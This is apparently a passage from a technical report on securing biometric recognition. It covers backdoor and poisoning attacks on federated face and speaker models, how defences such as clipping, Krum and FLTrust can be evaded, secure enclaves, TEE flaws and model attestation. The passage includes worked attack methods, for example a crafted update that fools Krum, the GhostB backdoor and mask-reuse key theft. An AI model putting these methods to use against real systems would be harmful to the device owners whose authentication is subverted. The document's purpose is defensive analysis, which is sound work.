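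The attacker can make up for this by taking part more often or using more devices. If honest updates don't undo the progress, one device needs to take part in 100 rounds, while ten devices taking part together need ten rounds. Random selection makes this much harder in a large population. If a server picks 100 of a million phones each round, any one phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so an attacker with one phone would need about a million rounds. An attacker who controlled 10,000 of the phones would have one in each round on average and would need about 100 rounds.

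Training on honest participants' data undoes a backdoor slowly, because that data rarely contains the trigger. Dao and colleagues attacked an image network for 300 rounds under plain averaging and then stopped. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and another 48 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. With a higher server learning rate, the network learned the backdoor faster but also forgot it faster. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

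Colluding attackers can also divide a trigger among themselves, so each device trains on only one piece. Earlier researchers reported that this worked better than giving the whole trigger to one attacker, but their comparison also changed the number of attackers. Lian, Zeng and Wang separated the two effects in 875 training runs (*SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, 2026). Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In one set-up with scaled updates, a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers.

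A split trigger complicates testing. Networks trained on the pieces responded to the best single piece a median of 86% as often as to the whole trigger. The attacker therefore has several partly working triggers, which a test that looks only for the complete pattern may miss.

### Checking the updates

Clipping applies the same limit to every update, while other methods try to discard or outweigh the bad ones. A small example with two weights and five devices shows how these other methods work. The honest devices send the updates A = (5, 0), B = (4, 3), C = (3, 4) and D = (4, −3), all of length 5. Device E belongs to an attacker who wants to move the model by (−6, 8) and sends five times that, (−30, 40).

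The table also covers a second case, in which D's owner looks unlike the other owners and D honestly sends (−4, −3). The table's first row shows what the server would get from the four honest devices alone.

| Method | D similar to the others | D unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the attacker | (4.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 1.0) |
| Plain average | (−2.8, 8.8) | (−4.4, 8.8) |
| Clipping at length 5 | (2.6, 1.6) | (1.0, 1.6) |
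| Coordinate-wise median | (4.0, 3.0) | (3.0, 3.0) |
| Trimmed mean | (3.7, 2.3) | (1.0, 2.3) |
| Krum | (4.0, 3.0) | (4.0, 3.0) |
| Trusted reference | (4.1, 0.8) | (4.2, 2.0) |

The server clips E's update to (−3, 4) and then averages the updates as usual. It doesn't need to identify anybody, and the attackers' influence grows in proportion to their share of the devices. Zhang and colleagues list clipping as assuming an honest majority, but a backdoor may need far less than half of the updates. Clipping doesn't alter an unusual person's update unless the update is also unusually long. If D had honestly sent an update of length 15, the server would have shortened it by two thirds.

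The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. For the first weight in the first case, the values are −30, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so the median is 4. A trimmed mean discards a set number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, which here gives (3 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.7. Both methods rely on attackers being in the minority, and the trimmed mean has to discard at least as many values at each end as there are attackers.

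These methods can erase what is specific to one person. In an extreme case, each phone changes only one weight, and no two phones change the same one. Most of the changes submitted for each weight are then zero, so the median is zero and the network learns nothing.

Krum selects one whole update and discards the others. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where n is the number of devices and f is the assumed number of attackers, and it selects the update with the lowest total. With five devices (A to E) and one assumed attacker, each total covers the two nearest updates. B's squared distances are 2 to C and 10 to A, so its total is 12. The other totals are 20 for A, 22 for C, 46 for D and 4,910 for E, so Krum selects B. Krum requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, which allows up to 48 attackers among 100 devices.

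That guarantee depends on honest updates being close together. Suppose ten phones take part, and the nine honest updates have length 1 and are all perpendicular, so the squared distance between any two of them is 2. The attacker sends an update of length 0.5 that is perpendicular to all the others, so its squared distance from each is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Krum scores each update by adding up its seven smallest squared distances to the others, and picks the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores 1.25 + 6 × 2 = 13.25 and the attacker's scores 7 × 1.25 = 8.75, so Krum applies the attacker's update in full. Real updates have more in common than these, but phones with one face each are closer to this case than most of the published tests are.

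Krum also performs poorly without sophisticated attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation methods on CIFAR-10 images distributed unevenly across 1,000 devices. Plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean each reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

A server with some clean data of its own can compute a reference update u₀ and compare the others with it. FLTrust, the best-known method of this kind, gives each device the weight

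Sᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

The method rescales all the updates to the length of u₀ and takes their weighted average. With u₀ = (5, 0), the weights of A, B, C and D in the first case are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. E's cosine is −0.6, so it gets no weight. The method doesn't need an honest majority because it relies on the server's data.

If D is unusual, its cosine is −0.8 and the method excludes it along with the attacker. In the first case, the trusted reference gave the result closest to the honest average. In the second, only Krum and the plain average were further from it. A face recognition company using this method therefore needs reference pictures of a wide range of people. Dao and colleagues leave out such methods because a server with clean data seems to defeat the purpose of federated learning, but a phone maker may well have pictures collected with consent in earlier studies.

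Finally, the server can clip the updates and add random noise to the average. The noise is meant to disrupt a backdoor, which depends on a fairly small, precise change, more than the network's ordinary behaviour, which many devices support. In the example, E's clipped update moves the average by a distance of 5/5 = 1, so random changes of about that size in each weight would often hide it. But each honest device's update also moves the average by 1, so the noise would hide that update equally well. If more attackers collude, they move the average further, and the server would have to add more noise.

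CRFL uses clipping and noise to guarantee some resistance to backdoors, but it reached only 64.1% accuracy in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues. FLAME needs less noise because it first groups the updates by direction and discards those outside the main group. An update from someone with an unusual face could again be among those discarded.

### Results from the newest benchmarks

Dao and colleagues let an attacker control 10% of the devices and compared two attacks. In the first, these devices sent scaled updates in a single round. In the second, the attacker poisoned the devices' data whenever the server picked them over 300 rounds. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column is for a trigger the attacker optimised against the current model.

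| Method | CIFAR-10, one scaled round | CIFAR-10, 300 rounds | FEMNIST, 300 rounds | FEMNIST, optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 65.2% | 97.6% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 98.0% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100.0% |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack but not the patient one. Krum showed roughly the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. It did worse against the scaled attack because the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. Clipping updates before applying Krum ought to remove the scaled attack's advantage. The trimmed mean made the patient attack more successful than plain averaging did, perhaps because it discarded honest values that would have diluted the backdoor.

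FEMNIST is the better guide to biometrics, since each device holds one writer's characters. Krum's figure there is only 0.2%, but it let through 96.5% of attacks that used rare, odd-looking characters instead of an added pattern. None of the checks in the table stopped the optimised trigger, partly because such triggers can work without poisoning. On CIFAR-10, optimised patterns made the model misclassify up to 60% of pictures before any poisoning, much as the sine wave fooled clean face networks.

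FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other, on the assumption that one attacker with many devices will send similar updates from all of them. It should suit biometrics better because it doesn't penalize differences between honest users, but in the same benchmark, the patient attack with a fixed pattern succeeded against it 98.3% of the time on FEMNIST. The attackers' devices held different data, as compromised phones would, so their updates may not have been similar enough for FoolsGold to reduce their weight.

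Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, in 2,040 combinations of settings. On handwritten digits, their seven data-poisoning attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time on average with plain averaging, 75.6% with clipping, 29.1% with Krum, 22.2% with FLAME and 18.8% with FLTrust. With Krum, average success was 12% and 20% under two training methods when all devices had similar data, and 39% and 46% when their data differed. With FLTrust, it stayed at about 20% or below in both situations, but the server's clean data resembled the devices' data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for devices whose data differ.

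The two benchmarks disagree about FLAME. Zhang and colleagues recommend it, but Dao and colleagues found that it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates in the patient attack on CIFAR-10. About 96% of the updates it removed were honest, and the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time. All devices took part in every round of the first benchmark, while the second picked ten out of 100 at random. A developer who relied on either result alone could misjudge how well FLAME would work.

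Many defences have had easier tests than these. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the studies they surveyed used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison, and about 40% used simplistic attacks. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) reports that Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust did not stop strong targeted backdoors in a different application, network intrusion detection.

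*BackDFL* (2026) extends the testing to networks without a central server, in which each device combines its neighbours' updates. It leaves out FLTrust because no central party exists to supply the trusted data. Door terminals in one building could train this way, but each would need to run the checks itself. The benchmark's seven datasets cover objects, clothing, traffic signs, handwriting and human activity, but not faces or voices.

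### A backdoor in federated speaker recognition

*Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports one of the few experiments on biometrics. In each round, the simulated server drew ten of 3,000 devices, always including one malicious device, and combined their updates by plain averaging.

The GhostB attack leaves the recordings unchanged. The attacker picks one or more units near the network's output and a value those units rarely take, such as 0.5. In every third round of local training, the attacker forces the units to that value and changes the labels to the target speaker. The network learns to output the target speaker whenever the units take that value. Later, a few ordinary recordings happen to produce the value, and the network classifies them as the target.

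Across two networks and three datasets, the attack succeeded every time this happened, even for speakers who weren't in the training data. It happened with 0.13% to 0.85% of recordings. Accuracy on normal recordings stayed between 97.9% and 99.8%.

The attacker can't choose when the backdoor activates, so GhostB is a poor way to break into a particular phone. If attempts were independent, someone with five tries would get in between 0.6% and 4% of the time. The backdoor is also much easier to find than one with a trigger. A tester who played 10,000 ordinary recordings would find between 13 and 85 of them attributed to the same person, and even the lower rate is 65 times Android's limit for false accepts.

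Assuming one compromised device in every round also favors the attacker. The attacker would need to control 300 of the 3,000 devices to average one among the ten chosen at random each round. A single compromised device would take part in one round out of 300 on average. In the experiment, plain averaging didn't remove the backdoor when the attacker kept contributing, but the results don't show how few contributions would be enough.

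### The dispute over production systems

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger by overestimating how many devices attackers could control. In attack studies, they often assume that 25% of participants are malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its installed base of about a billion.

They also tested attacks that try to make a model worse for everyone, using much smaller shares of compromised devices. With plain averaging, poisoned data on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST and from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. A simple limit on how much data each device can contribute was an effective defence. When attackers manipulated their updates directly, 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy to 73.4% on FEMNIST and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. With clipping or another robust method, even 1% of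 devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

A ten-point loss on FEMNIST is serious, so calling plain averaging highly robust seems too generous. The case for clipping is much stronger, because it adds almost no work for the server and protected the model about as well as complicated methods did in these tests.

However, these results concern general damage, not backdoors, which can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their backdoor using eight participants, 0.01% of the total and the same share as in the attacks on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. A maker can therefore be safe from a collapse in accuracy and still be exposed to a backdoor.

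In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 devices with uneven data, computing power and connections. Between 1% and 10% of the devices were malicious, and none of these scaled their updates. The server picked ten devices at random in each round. Several attacks that had looked almost unbeatable under ideal conditions became weak or erratic, especially on tabular data. One reached a high success rate on shopping records but ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. But several attacks still worked well on images and text. The researchers conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, but a more selective and unstable one than the literature suggests.

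Part of their reasoning understates what an attacker can do. They calculate that a device with a 10% chance of being picked each round has only a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. That is correct for one device, but an attacker who controls ten of the 100 devices will have at least one taking part in about 67% of rounds, and the attack doesn't need consecutive rounds. The calculation is more convincing against attacks that need several devices at once, because an attacker would have to compromise about 71 of the 100 devices to control at least four of the ten picked devices in 99% of rounds.

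Other researchers have looked for attacks that work within these realistic limits. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts all the practical settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended. *XFED* (2026) drops the assumption that the attackers coordinate, since malware or a bad software update could compromise many devices independently. An attacker may also be able to register fake devices, which is easier than breaking into real ones.

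The number of devices an attacker can get hold of also depends on the product. One per cent of a billion phones is ten million, but one per cent of 2,000 door terminals is 20. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, in *SLAPP*, point out that operators often install many identical small devices, so one software flaw may give an attacker all of them. A maker of door terminals therefore has more reason to worry about federated poisoning than a maker of popular phones, and has fewer honest devices to dilute the attack.

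### Checking updates that the server can't see

An update can reveal something about the data it was computed from. This is a particular problem for face recognition, because if a phone also trains the direction that represents its owner in the final layer, that direction ends up close to the owner's template. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can compute only their sum.

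In a common version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the values of one weight are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. A and B share the number 70, A and C share −20, and B and C share 15. The devices send:

A: 5 + 70 − 20 = 55  
B: 4 − 70 + 15 = −51  
C: 3 + 20 − 15 = 8

The three messages look random, but they add up to 12, the same as 5 + 4 + 3. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and must handle devices that drop out before the end.

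With secure aggregation, the server can't clip a long update, find a median or measure the distances that Krum needs. If a malicious device sends 300 in place of 3, the server receives only an unusual total and can't identify which device caused it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that anomaly detection was impossible in federated learning for this reason, because it requires access to the updates. Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server with access to everything, so their results for Krum and the median don't apply to a system with secure aggregation.

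Chen and colleagues respond that many systems don't hide the updates. Their survey of nine industry federated learning platforms lists secure aggregation for only four, though three of the other five offer encryption or joint computation between several parties, which can also hide updates. Only two of the nine list any defence against poisoning, and both include Krum. Most of these platforms are toolkits, so the survey covers the protections developers can easily switch on and doesn't establish which ones phone makers use.

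The server can enforce the size limit without seeing the updates by requiring each device to prove that its update complies. RoFL (Lycklama et al., 2023) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This stops model replacement in a single round, but not a gradual attack whose updates each stay within the limit. The proofs also require extra computation on the phone.

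The server can instead add up the updates in small groups and compare the group averages. However, it then learns more about each person than it would from one large sum, and an attacker has more influence than if the server could clip individual updates. Suppose a server divides 100 devices into ten groups of ten and clips each group's average. One attacker can send an update large enough to outweigh the nine honest ones in its group and push the group's average to the clipping limit, which moves the final model by up to a tenth of that limit. If the server could clip individual updates, the attacker could move the model by only a hundredth of the limit.

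Several servers could in principle compute Krum or a median jointly if each held part of every update and they didn't collude. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because Krum compares the updates from every pair of devices. For 100 devices, that is 4,950 distances, each calculated over perhaps a million weights. An isolated processor on the server could do the same work much faster, but the devices would have to trust it with their updates.

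Secure aggregation doesn't hide the finished model, so the maker can still test it for hidden behaviour before sending it out. The maker can also keep earlier versions and restore one if a test fails, although it won't know which devices to exclude. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes would move the check to the device, where trusted hardware proves that an update came from real sensor data and correct training without revealing the data.

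## What secure enclaves protect

An administrator could plant a template in Windows Hello because the program that compares faces kept its data where administrators could change it. This is normal, because the operating system manages every program's memory. A secure enclave is a processor, or a mode of a processor, whose memory the operating system can't read or change. If face matching runs there, malware that takes over the rest of the device can't rewrite the template or the network's weights. But many of the attacks described so far don't go through the operating system, and an enclave does little against those.

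### How isolation works

An iPhone's secure enclave is a small processor on the same chip as the main one, and it runs only its own software. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on that software whenever the phone starts. If the signature is wrong, the enclave stays unusable until the chip resets.

The enclave uses a region of the phone's ordinary memory, so it has to protect whatever it puts there. It encrypts each block with a random key that changes at every start-up, and stores a tag with it:

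tag = MAC(K; block, anti-replay value)

When the enclave reads the block back, it recalculates the tag. If a Rowhammer attack has flipped even one bit, the two tags differ and the enclave rejects all requests until the phone restarts. An attempt to plant a backdoor in the weights this way would therefore only lock the owner out.

The anti-replay value stops an attacker from restoring an old copy of a memory block. Suppose a block contains the number of failed face matches. The attacker copies the block when the number is 0, fails four times and restores the copy. The old tag is still correct for the old contents, but the anti-replay value has changed, so the enclave rejects the block. The anti-replay values are also stored in ordinary memory. A tree of further values protects them, and the top of the tree is inside the chip.

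For permanent storage, the enclave encrypts biometric data with keys that depend on a number fused into the chip at the factory. Apple has no copy of this number, which is different in every device, so a template from another iPhone wouldn't decrypt, whereas ERNW was able to move a Windows template from one PC to another. A separate storage chip, which only the enclave can access, helps the enclave reject outdated data after somebody enrolls or deletes a face or fingerprint.

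The same chip protects the passcode, which controls enrolment. In iPhones first released since autumn 2020, it counts each guess before checking it, so an attacker who cuts the power after a wrong guess has still used up an attempt.

The enclave also has to verify that biometric data came from the real sensor. The Face ID camera signs its images and depth maps. A built-in fingerprint sensor shares a secret key with its enclave, so the main processor can pass on the scans but, according to Apple, can't read them. A fake camera, like the USB device used to bypass Windows face recognition in 2021, wouldn't have the right key.

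An enclave can also protect the result of a match. If it only reported "match" to the operating system, malware could send an app the same report even if no face was scanned. It is safer for isolated hardware to hold a signing key and use it only after a match. The app's server then sends a random number and checks that it comes back signed with that key. Malware can block the signature but can't forge it.

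### Three designs

Apple builds both the phone and the enclave. Android's compatibility requirements apply to many manufacturers, who can meet them with different hardware. Microsoft also has to support PCs from many manufacturers, and its protected mode, Enhanced Sign-in Security, is available on only some of them.

| | Apple, Face ID | Android, Class 3 | Windows, Enhanced Sign-in Security |
|---|---|---|---|
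| Where matching runs | Secure Enclave and a protected neural-network processor | Processor mode, separate chip or protected virtual machine | Memory that Windows can't read; fingerprints on the sensor itself |
| Camera path | Signed images and depth maps | No changes to frames outside the isolated environment | Camera writes directly to protected memory |
| Templates | Encrypted, with keys tied to the device | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted, with keys available only to the protected side |
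| Availability | Every device with Face ID | Every sensor in this class | PCs with compatible hardware, if the mode is on |

Class 3 is Android's strongest class of biometric sensor, and the only one that can release stored keys to other companies' apps. It has the same isolation rules as Class 2. The two classes differ mainly in how often they may accept fakes and imitators, which is at most 7% of the time for Class 3 and 20% for Class 2.

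Android's ban on injecting false biometric data covers both classes. Embeddings can't leave the isolated environment unencrypted, so in practice the embedding network has to run inside it.

Some of the rules leave gaps that an attacker could use. If a phone recognises faces with a single colour camera, the rules let the operating system read the frames but not change them, for instance to show a preview during enrolment. Malware could collect pictures of the owner this way, and Lovisotto and colleagues needed only one picture to design their poison samples.

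Android also recommends, but doesn't require, that the isolated environment itself limit the rate of attempts. If the operating system enforces the limit instead, malware might remove it. Even an intact Class 3 phone may allow up to 20 failed matches before it requires the passcode, while an iPhone allows five. When Lovisotto and colleagues knew the network, about two in ten of their poison samples failed, so they could have finished their ten injections well within Android's limit.

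### How Windows blocks a planted template

Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes how to isolate face matching without a separate processor. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, reserves memory that Windows and its administrators can't access. The face-matching program runs in that memory and creates the face templates.

The encrypted templates are still stored on the ordinary disk, but the keys are available only inside the protected memory. An administrator therefore can't decrypt a template, attach it to another account and re-encrypt it. Copying over a template from the attacker's own laptop doesn't work either, because the target machine's keys can't decrypt it. Feeding in a picture of the victim should also fail, since the camera writes straight into protected memory.

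The sign-in key is also protected. When Windows starts, the protected software sets up a secure channel to the PC's security chip, the TPM. After a biometric match, it uses this channel to authorise use of the key. Software running outside the protected memory can't send that authorisation, even with administrator rights.

An administrator could still lock the user out by deleting or damaging the template file. It is less clear whether the system would accept a restored file that is old but genuine, because Microsoft doesn't describe anything like Apple's anti-replay storage.

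Oßwald, one of the ERNW researchers who planted the templates, independently supports the main claim. BornCity reports that Oßwald called the mode "very effective in defending against this attack".

The AMD ThinkPads that couldn't use the mode had no secure camera sensor. Microsoft now enables the mode by default on all Copilot+ PCs, including those with AMD and Qualcomm processors, though some of them have no compatible built-in sensor. Processor brand alone is therefore too simple a guide to buying a PC today, although Biometric Update reported that PCs without Intel chips may lack a secure camera sensor.

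To protect faces, a PC needs all of the following:

- a TPM 2.0 chip and support for the hypervisor's protected memory
- a compatible infrared camera and chipset
- firmware in which the manufacturer has registered the camera as a secure device

The mode doesn't support external cameras, so a desktop PC with a separate webcam can't use it for face recognition. It does support compatible external fingerprint readers.

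The owner of a suitable PC may also have switched the mode off to sign in with an incompatible camera or fingerprint reader, which Windows otherwise won't accept. On a PC where nobody has set the mode up yet, the first sensor enrolled determines whether the mode is on, and Microsoft explains that an incompatible one leaves it off. The setting covers the whole machine, so one person's old fingerprint reader can remove the protection from everyone who uses the PC. Companies can check the setting on each machine or look in the Windows event log, which records whether each sensor runs in isolation.

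Upgrading to the mode should also remove any template that an attacker planted earlier, because Windows deletes the existing unprotected enrolments and everyone has to enrol again.

### What gets past an enclave

An enclave protects the recognition process from interference, but it can't tell whether the process started with good data. The effect is different at each of the five points where an attacker can corrupt a biometric device:

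| Point of attack | What the enclave stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | A backdoor that the network learned before it reached the device |
| Delivered model | Malware that edits the weights on the device | A backdoor in the version that the maker signed |
| Enrolled template | Malware or an administrator rewriting or swapping templates | Someone with the passcode enrolling another face; a mask or striped light at enrolment |
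| Updated template | False pictures injected behind the sensor; edits to stored samples | A poison sample that the real sensor captures and the threshold accepts |
| Shared federated model | Malware altering an update, if training runs inside | Doctored samples shown to the sensor; false updates from other devices |

The enclave protects the delivered model only if it checks a signature on the weights and keeps them in protected memory. Android's biometric rules don't explicitly require the signature check, though a manufacturer may need one to meet the broader ban on injected data. Even a perfect signature check only establishes who issued the file. If a supplier sold the manufacturer a backdoored liveness-detection model, the manufacturer would sign it, and the enclave would protect the backdoored model from tampering.

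Template drift also happens without any unauthorised change to stored data. When an attacker wears coloured glasses and the phone accepts the picture, the enclave adds a genuine sensor reading to the template, as its designers intended.

Securing the sensor path has a similar limit. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business Past and Present Attacks* (2025) describes how researchers from the company SySS signed in to Windows Hello with a paper printout in 2017. A signed or encrypted camera feed would have delivered an image of the printout as reliably as one of a face, so the liveness check has to stop this kind of attack.

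Isolation also makes some defences harder to add. The direction test for poisoned updates requires the embeddings, which are not allowed to leave the enclave unencrypted, so only the device's maker can install the test. Independent researchers who want to inspect a phone's face network for a backdoor may first have to break the enclave's protection against attackers.

### The cost of running a network inside

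A simple way to protect a whole network is to run all of it in the enclave. *SPOILER* (Kang, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take up to 50 times as long as running it on a graphics processor. An enclave often has only an ordinary processor and little memory. The paper's test device, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, had 48 megabytes of secure memory, and an earlier method that put just the last two layers of a network in the enclave often ran out of it.

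The overhead matters less for unlocking a phone. A face network with a million weights takes up four megabytes at full precision and one at 8 bits. Android recommends that a phone unlock within a second of detecting the face or finger. Networks that take 20 milliseconds in total on a graphics processor would just meet that target if they took 50 times as long and nothing else took any time. A door camera that has to process many faces a second has much less time for each.

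Apple avoids most of the slowdown with special hardware. Since the A14 chip, the phone's neural-network processor has had a secure mode for Face ID. A hardware controller switches the processor between this mode and ordinary apps, and clears its state at each switch. The secure mode has its own encryption key and memory range.

Without such hardware, designers can put part of the network inside the enclave and leave the rest outside. Most of these designs are meant to stop an attacker from copying the network or the user's data, but they don't necessarily stop an attacker from changing the result.

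SPOILER divides the work between a large exposed network on the graphics processor and a small one in the enclave. The two run at the same time. If the next step takes 4 milliseconds outside and 3 inside, the device waits 4 milliseconds instead of 7. Training minimises

L = β · CE(combined, y) + (1 − β) · KD(combined, teacher) − λ · CE(exposed, y)

CE measures the error against the correct label y, and KD measures the difference from a teacher network's answers. The first two terms make the combined network accurate. The last term has a minus sign, so training pushes the exposed network to give wrong answers when used by itself. Kang and colleagues call this "self-poisoning", although here the maker does it as a defence.

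One test of SPOILER used an attacker who copies the exposed weights and then trains on the device's answers to 1% of the training images. With the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's copy was only 12.36% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. An attacker who saw none of the device's weights and started from a public network reached 57.56%, so using SPOILER's exposed weights left the attacker worse off than not having them. The combined network was 95.84% accurate, slightly better than an ordinary network's 95.44%.

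Kang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the operating system, but they test only theft. Such an attacker could also change the exposed network, which supplies the input for the small network in the enclave. SPOILER has no check that would detect such a change, and the experiments don't measure how much it could alter the output.

Split inference is meant to protect the user's data from an untrustworthy model. *Protect Data Confidentiality for On-device Machine Learning through Split Inference*, by Wang and Habib, describes a prototype in which one enclave runs the first layer of a MobileNet and another runs the last. The layers between them, which perform nearly all the computation, run outside the enclaves. An attacker there can see the intermediate values but should find it difficult to reconstruct the input image or the model's output.

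This made each inference between 71% and 430% slower. Most of the extra time went on encrypting the picture and sending it to the first enclave, so the smallest network had the highest overhead. Those two steps took 4.3 times as long as running the smallest network, but about 0.6 times as long as running the largest. The test used an emulated processor, and the figures could be quite different on real hardware. The overhead might also be lower for a face recogniser, because a 112 by 112 crop has a quarter of the pixels of the 224 by 224 pictures in the test.

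Wang and Habib explicitly do not address integrity and assume an attacker who only wants to read data. Someone who could write to the exposed layers could replace them with backdoored ones, and both enclaves would keep working normally.

Keeping the model secret still gives some protection against poisoning. For example, the poisoning glasses that Lovisotto and colleagues designed on one network rarely worked against another. An attacker also needs the weights to edit the last layer or carry out most bit-flip attacks. But an attacker can use a backdoor planted before delivery without stealing the model.

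A partial design can protect integrity if the enclave checks the work done outside. Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, does this for the multiplications that make up most of a network. Suppose the outside processor has to calculate y = xW. The enclave chooses a secret random vector r and calculates Wr once in advance. It then accepts the answer only if

y · r = x · (Wr)

For example, let x = (2, 1), let the rows of W be (1, 3) and (2, 0), and let r = (5, 7). The correct answer is y = (4, 6), and Wr = (26, 10), so y · r and x · (Wr) both equal 62. If malware changes the answer to (4, 8), y · r becomes 76 and the enclave rejects the answer.

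For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full calculation takes 262,144 multiplications and the check takes 1,024. An attacker who doesn't know r has almost no chance of finding a false answer that passes, provided r comes from a large enough range of numbers. The check would expose weights that malware had edited on the device, but it would never detect a backdoor in the original W.

### When the isolation fails

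On many Android phones, several small programs share the isolated environment. One may handle fingerprints, while others manage keys or copy protection for films. The operating system sends them requests, so malware that controls the operating system can look for a request that a program mishandles.

*Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022), by Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, found such a flaw in the program that protected keys on Samsung Galaxy phones. Encryption of this kind combines each secret with a mask, which the program must never use twice. The researchers could make it repeat one. If the program encrypts keys k₁ and k₂ with the same mask m, the results are

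c₁ = k₁ ⊕ m  
c₂ = k₂ ⊕ m

An attacker who knows k₁ can calculate m from c₁ and then k₂ from c₂. Newer models used a safer format, but the researchers could make them revert to the old one. They stole keys and didn't alter a template, but a stolen key can be just as useful to an attacker, because a phone matches a face in order to release a key.

Fixing a flaw doesn't help if the attacker can reinstall the old program, whose signature is still valid. The phone needs a protected record of the oldest version it may load:

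version of the program ≥ minimum version

Rollback protection makes a device refuse any trusted program older than a minimum version, and the maker has to raise that minimum after every serious fix. In *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer studied 35,541 trusted programs from 1,330 firmware images by five major phone vendors and found severe weaknesses in this protection. They broke into two trusted environments on fully updated phones. An attacker who controlled the whole environment would presumably also control the fingerprint or face templates.

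Nobody can replace the start-up code in Apple's secure enclave, which prevents rollback but also means an update can't repair a flaw in it. Since the A13 chip, a separate monitor has recorded which software the enclave started. Some keys depend on that record, so a flaw in the start-up code alone shouldn't release them.

Physical attacks can bypass software protection. Hommes and colleagues activated backdoors in a microcontroller with electromagnetic pulses and brief disturbances to the power supply. Apple's enclave monitors its voltage and clock and stops if either leaves the safe range. That should catch many power disturbances, but perhaps not an electromagnetic pulse aimed at one small part of the chip. A cheap door terminal may have no such monitors, and an attacker can spend more time alone with it than with someone's phone.

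The best-known recent attacks on memory, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, target servers. All three were presented in 2025 and place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory modules. Encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext on these servers, so an attacker can recognise repeated values or, in Battering RAM, put old ones back.

These attacks don't carry over directly to phones, because phone memory is soldered in place, often on top of the processor, which leaves no socket for the extra board. Apple's anti-replay values should also stop an attacker from restoring old data, although they don't by themselves prevent someone from watching the encrypted traffic. The attacks matter more for federated learning, where a maker might use an isolated server processor to check updates that would otherwise be hidden. The maker would then have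 to control who can open that server.

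## Attestation of models and of training data

A bank's server can't look inside a phone to check whether an enclave is protecting its face recognition network. With attestation, hardware in the phone signs a statement about the software and models the phone has loaded, and the server decides whether to accept it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the standard roles and messages for such exchanges. Signed statements can also cover who released a model and what data it was trained on.

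### From start-up to a signed reply

The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a security chip or enclave, where ordinary software can't read it. When the device starts, permanent code computes a hash of the first program before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a whole file, and in practice no two different files have the same hash. The first program then hashes the second, and so on, until the last program hashes the model file while loading it.

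The chip combines these hashes, called measurements, in a register R. Each new measurement m changes the register to

R ← H(R, m)

where H is the hash function. Microsoft uses this method on its Azure servers, where software can read the register or extend it with another measurement, but can't set it to a chosen value. A modified program can lie about whatever it loads next, but it can't remove its own hash, because the program before it has already recorded that.

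As a small example, suppose H starts at 0 and, for each number in order, multiplies the running result by 31, adds the number and keeps the remainder after division by 997. A model with the weights 12, 7 and 30 gives running results of 12, 379 and 812, so its hash is 812. If the operating system's hash is 205 and the face program's is 641, the register goes from 0 to 205 after the operating system loads, to 17 after the face program loads and to 342 after the model loads.

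The server now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before, such as 58,213. As GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* describes, the chip combines the challenge with the register's value and signs the result. The server checks the signature and the challenge, then looks for 342 on its list of approved values.

Suppose someone changes the second weight from 7 to 8. The model's hash becomes 843 and the register ends at 373. Malware on the device could send the honest reply or try to hide the change:

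| Reply | Register value | Signature valid? | Challenge current? | Server's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 342 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| One weight changed | 373 | Yes | Yes | Reject |
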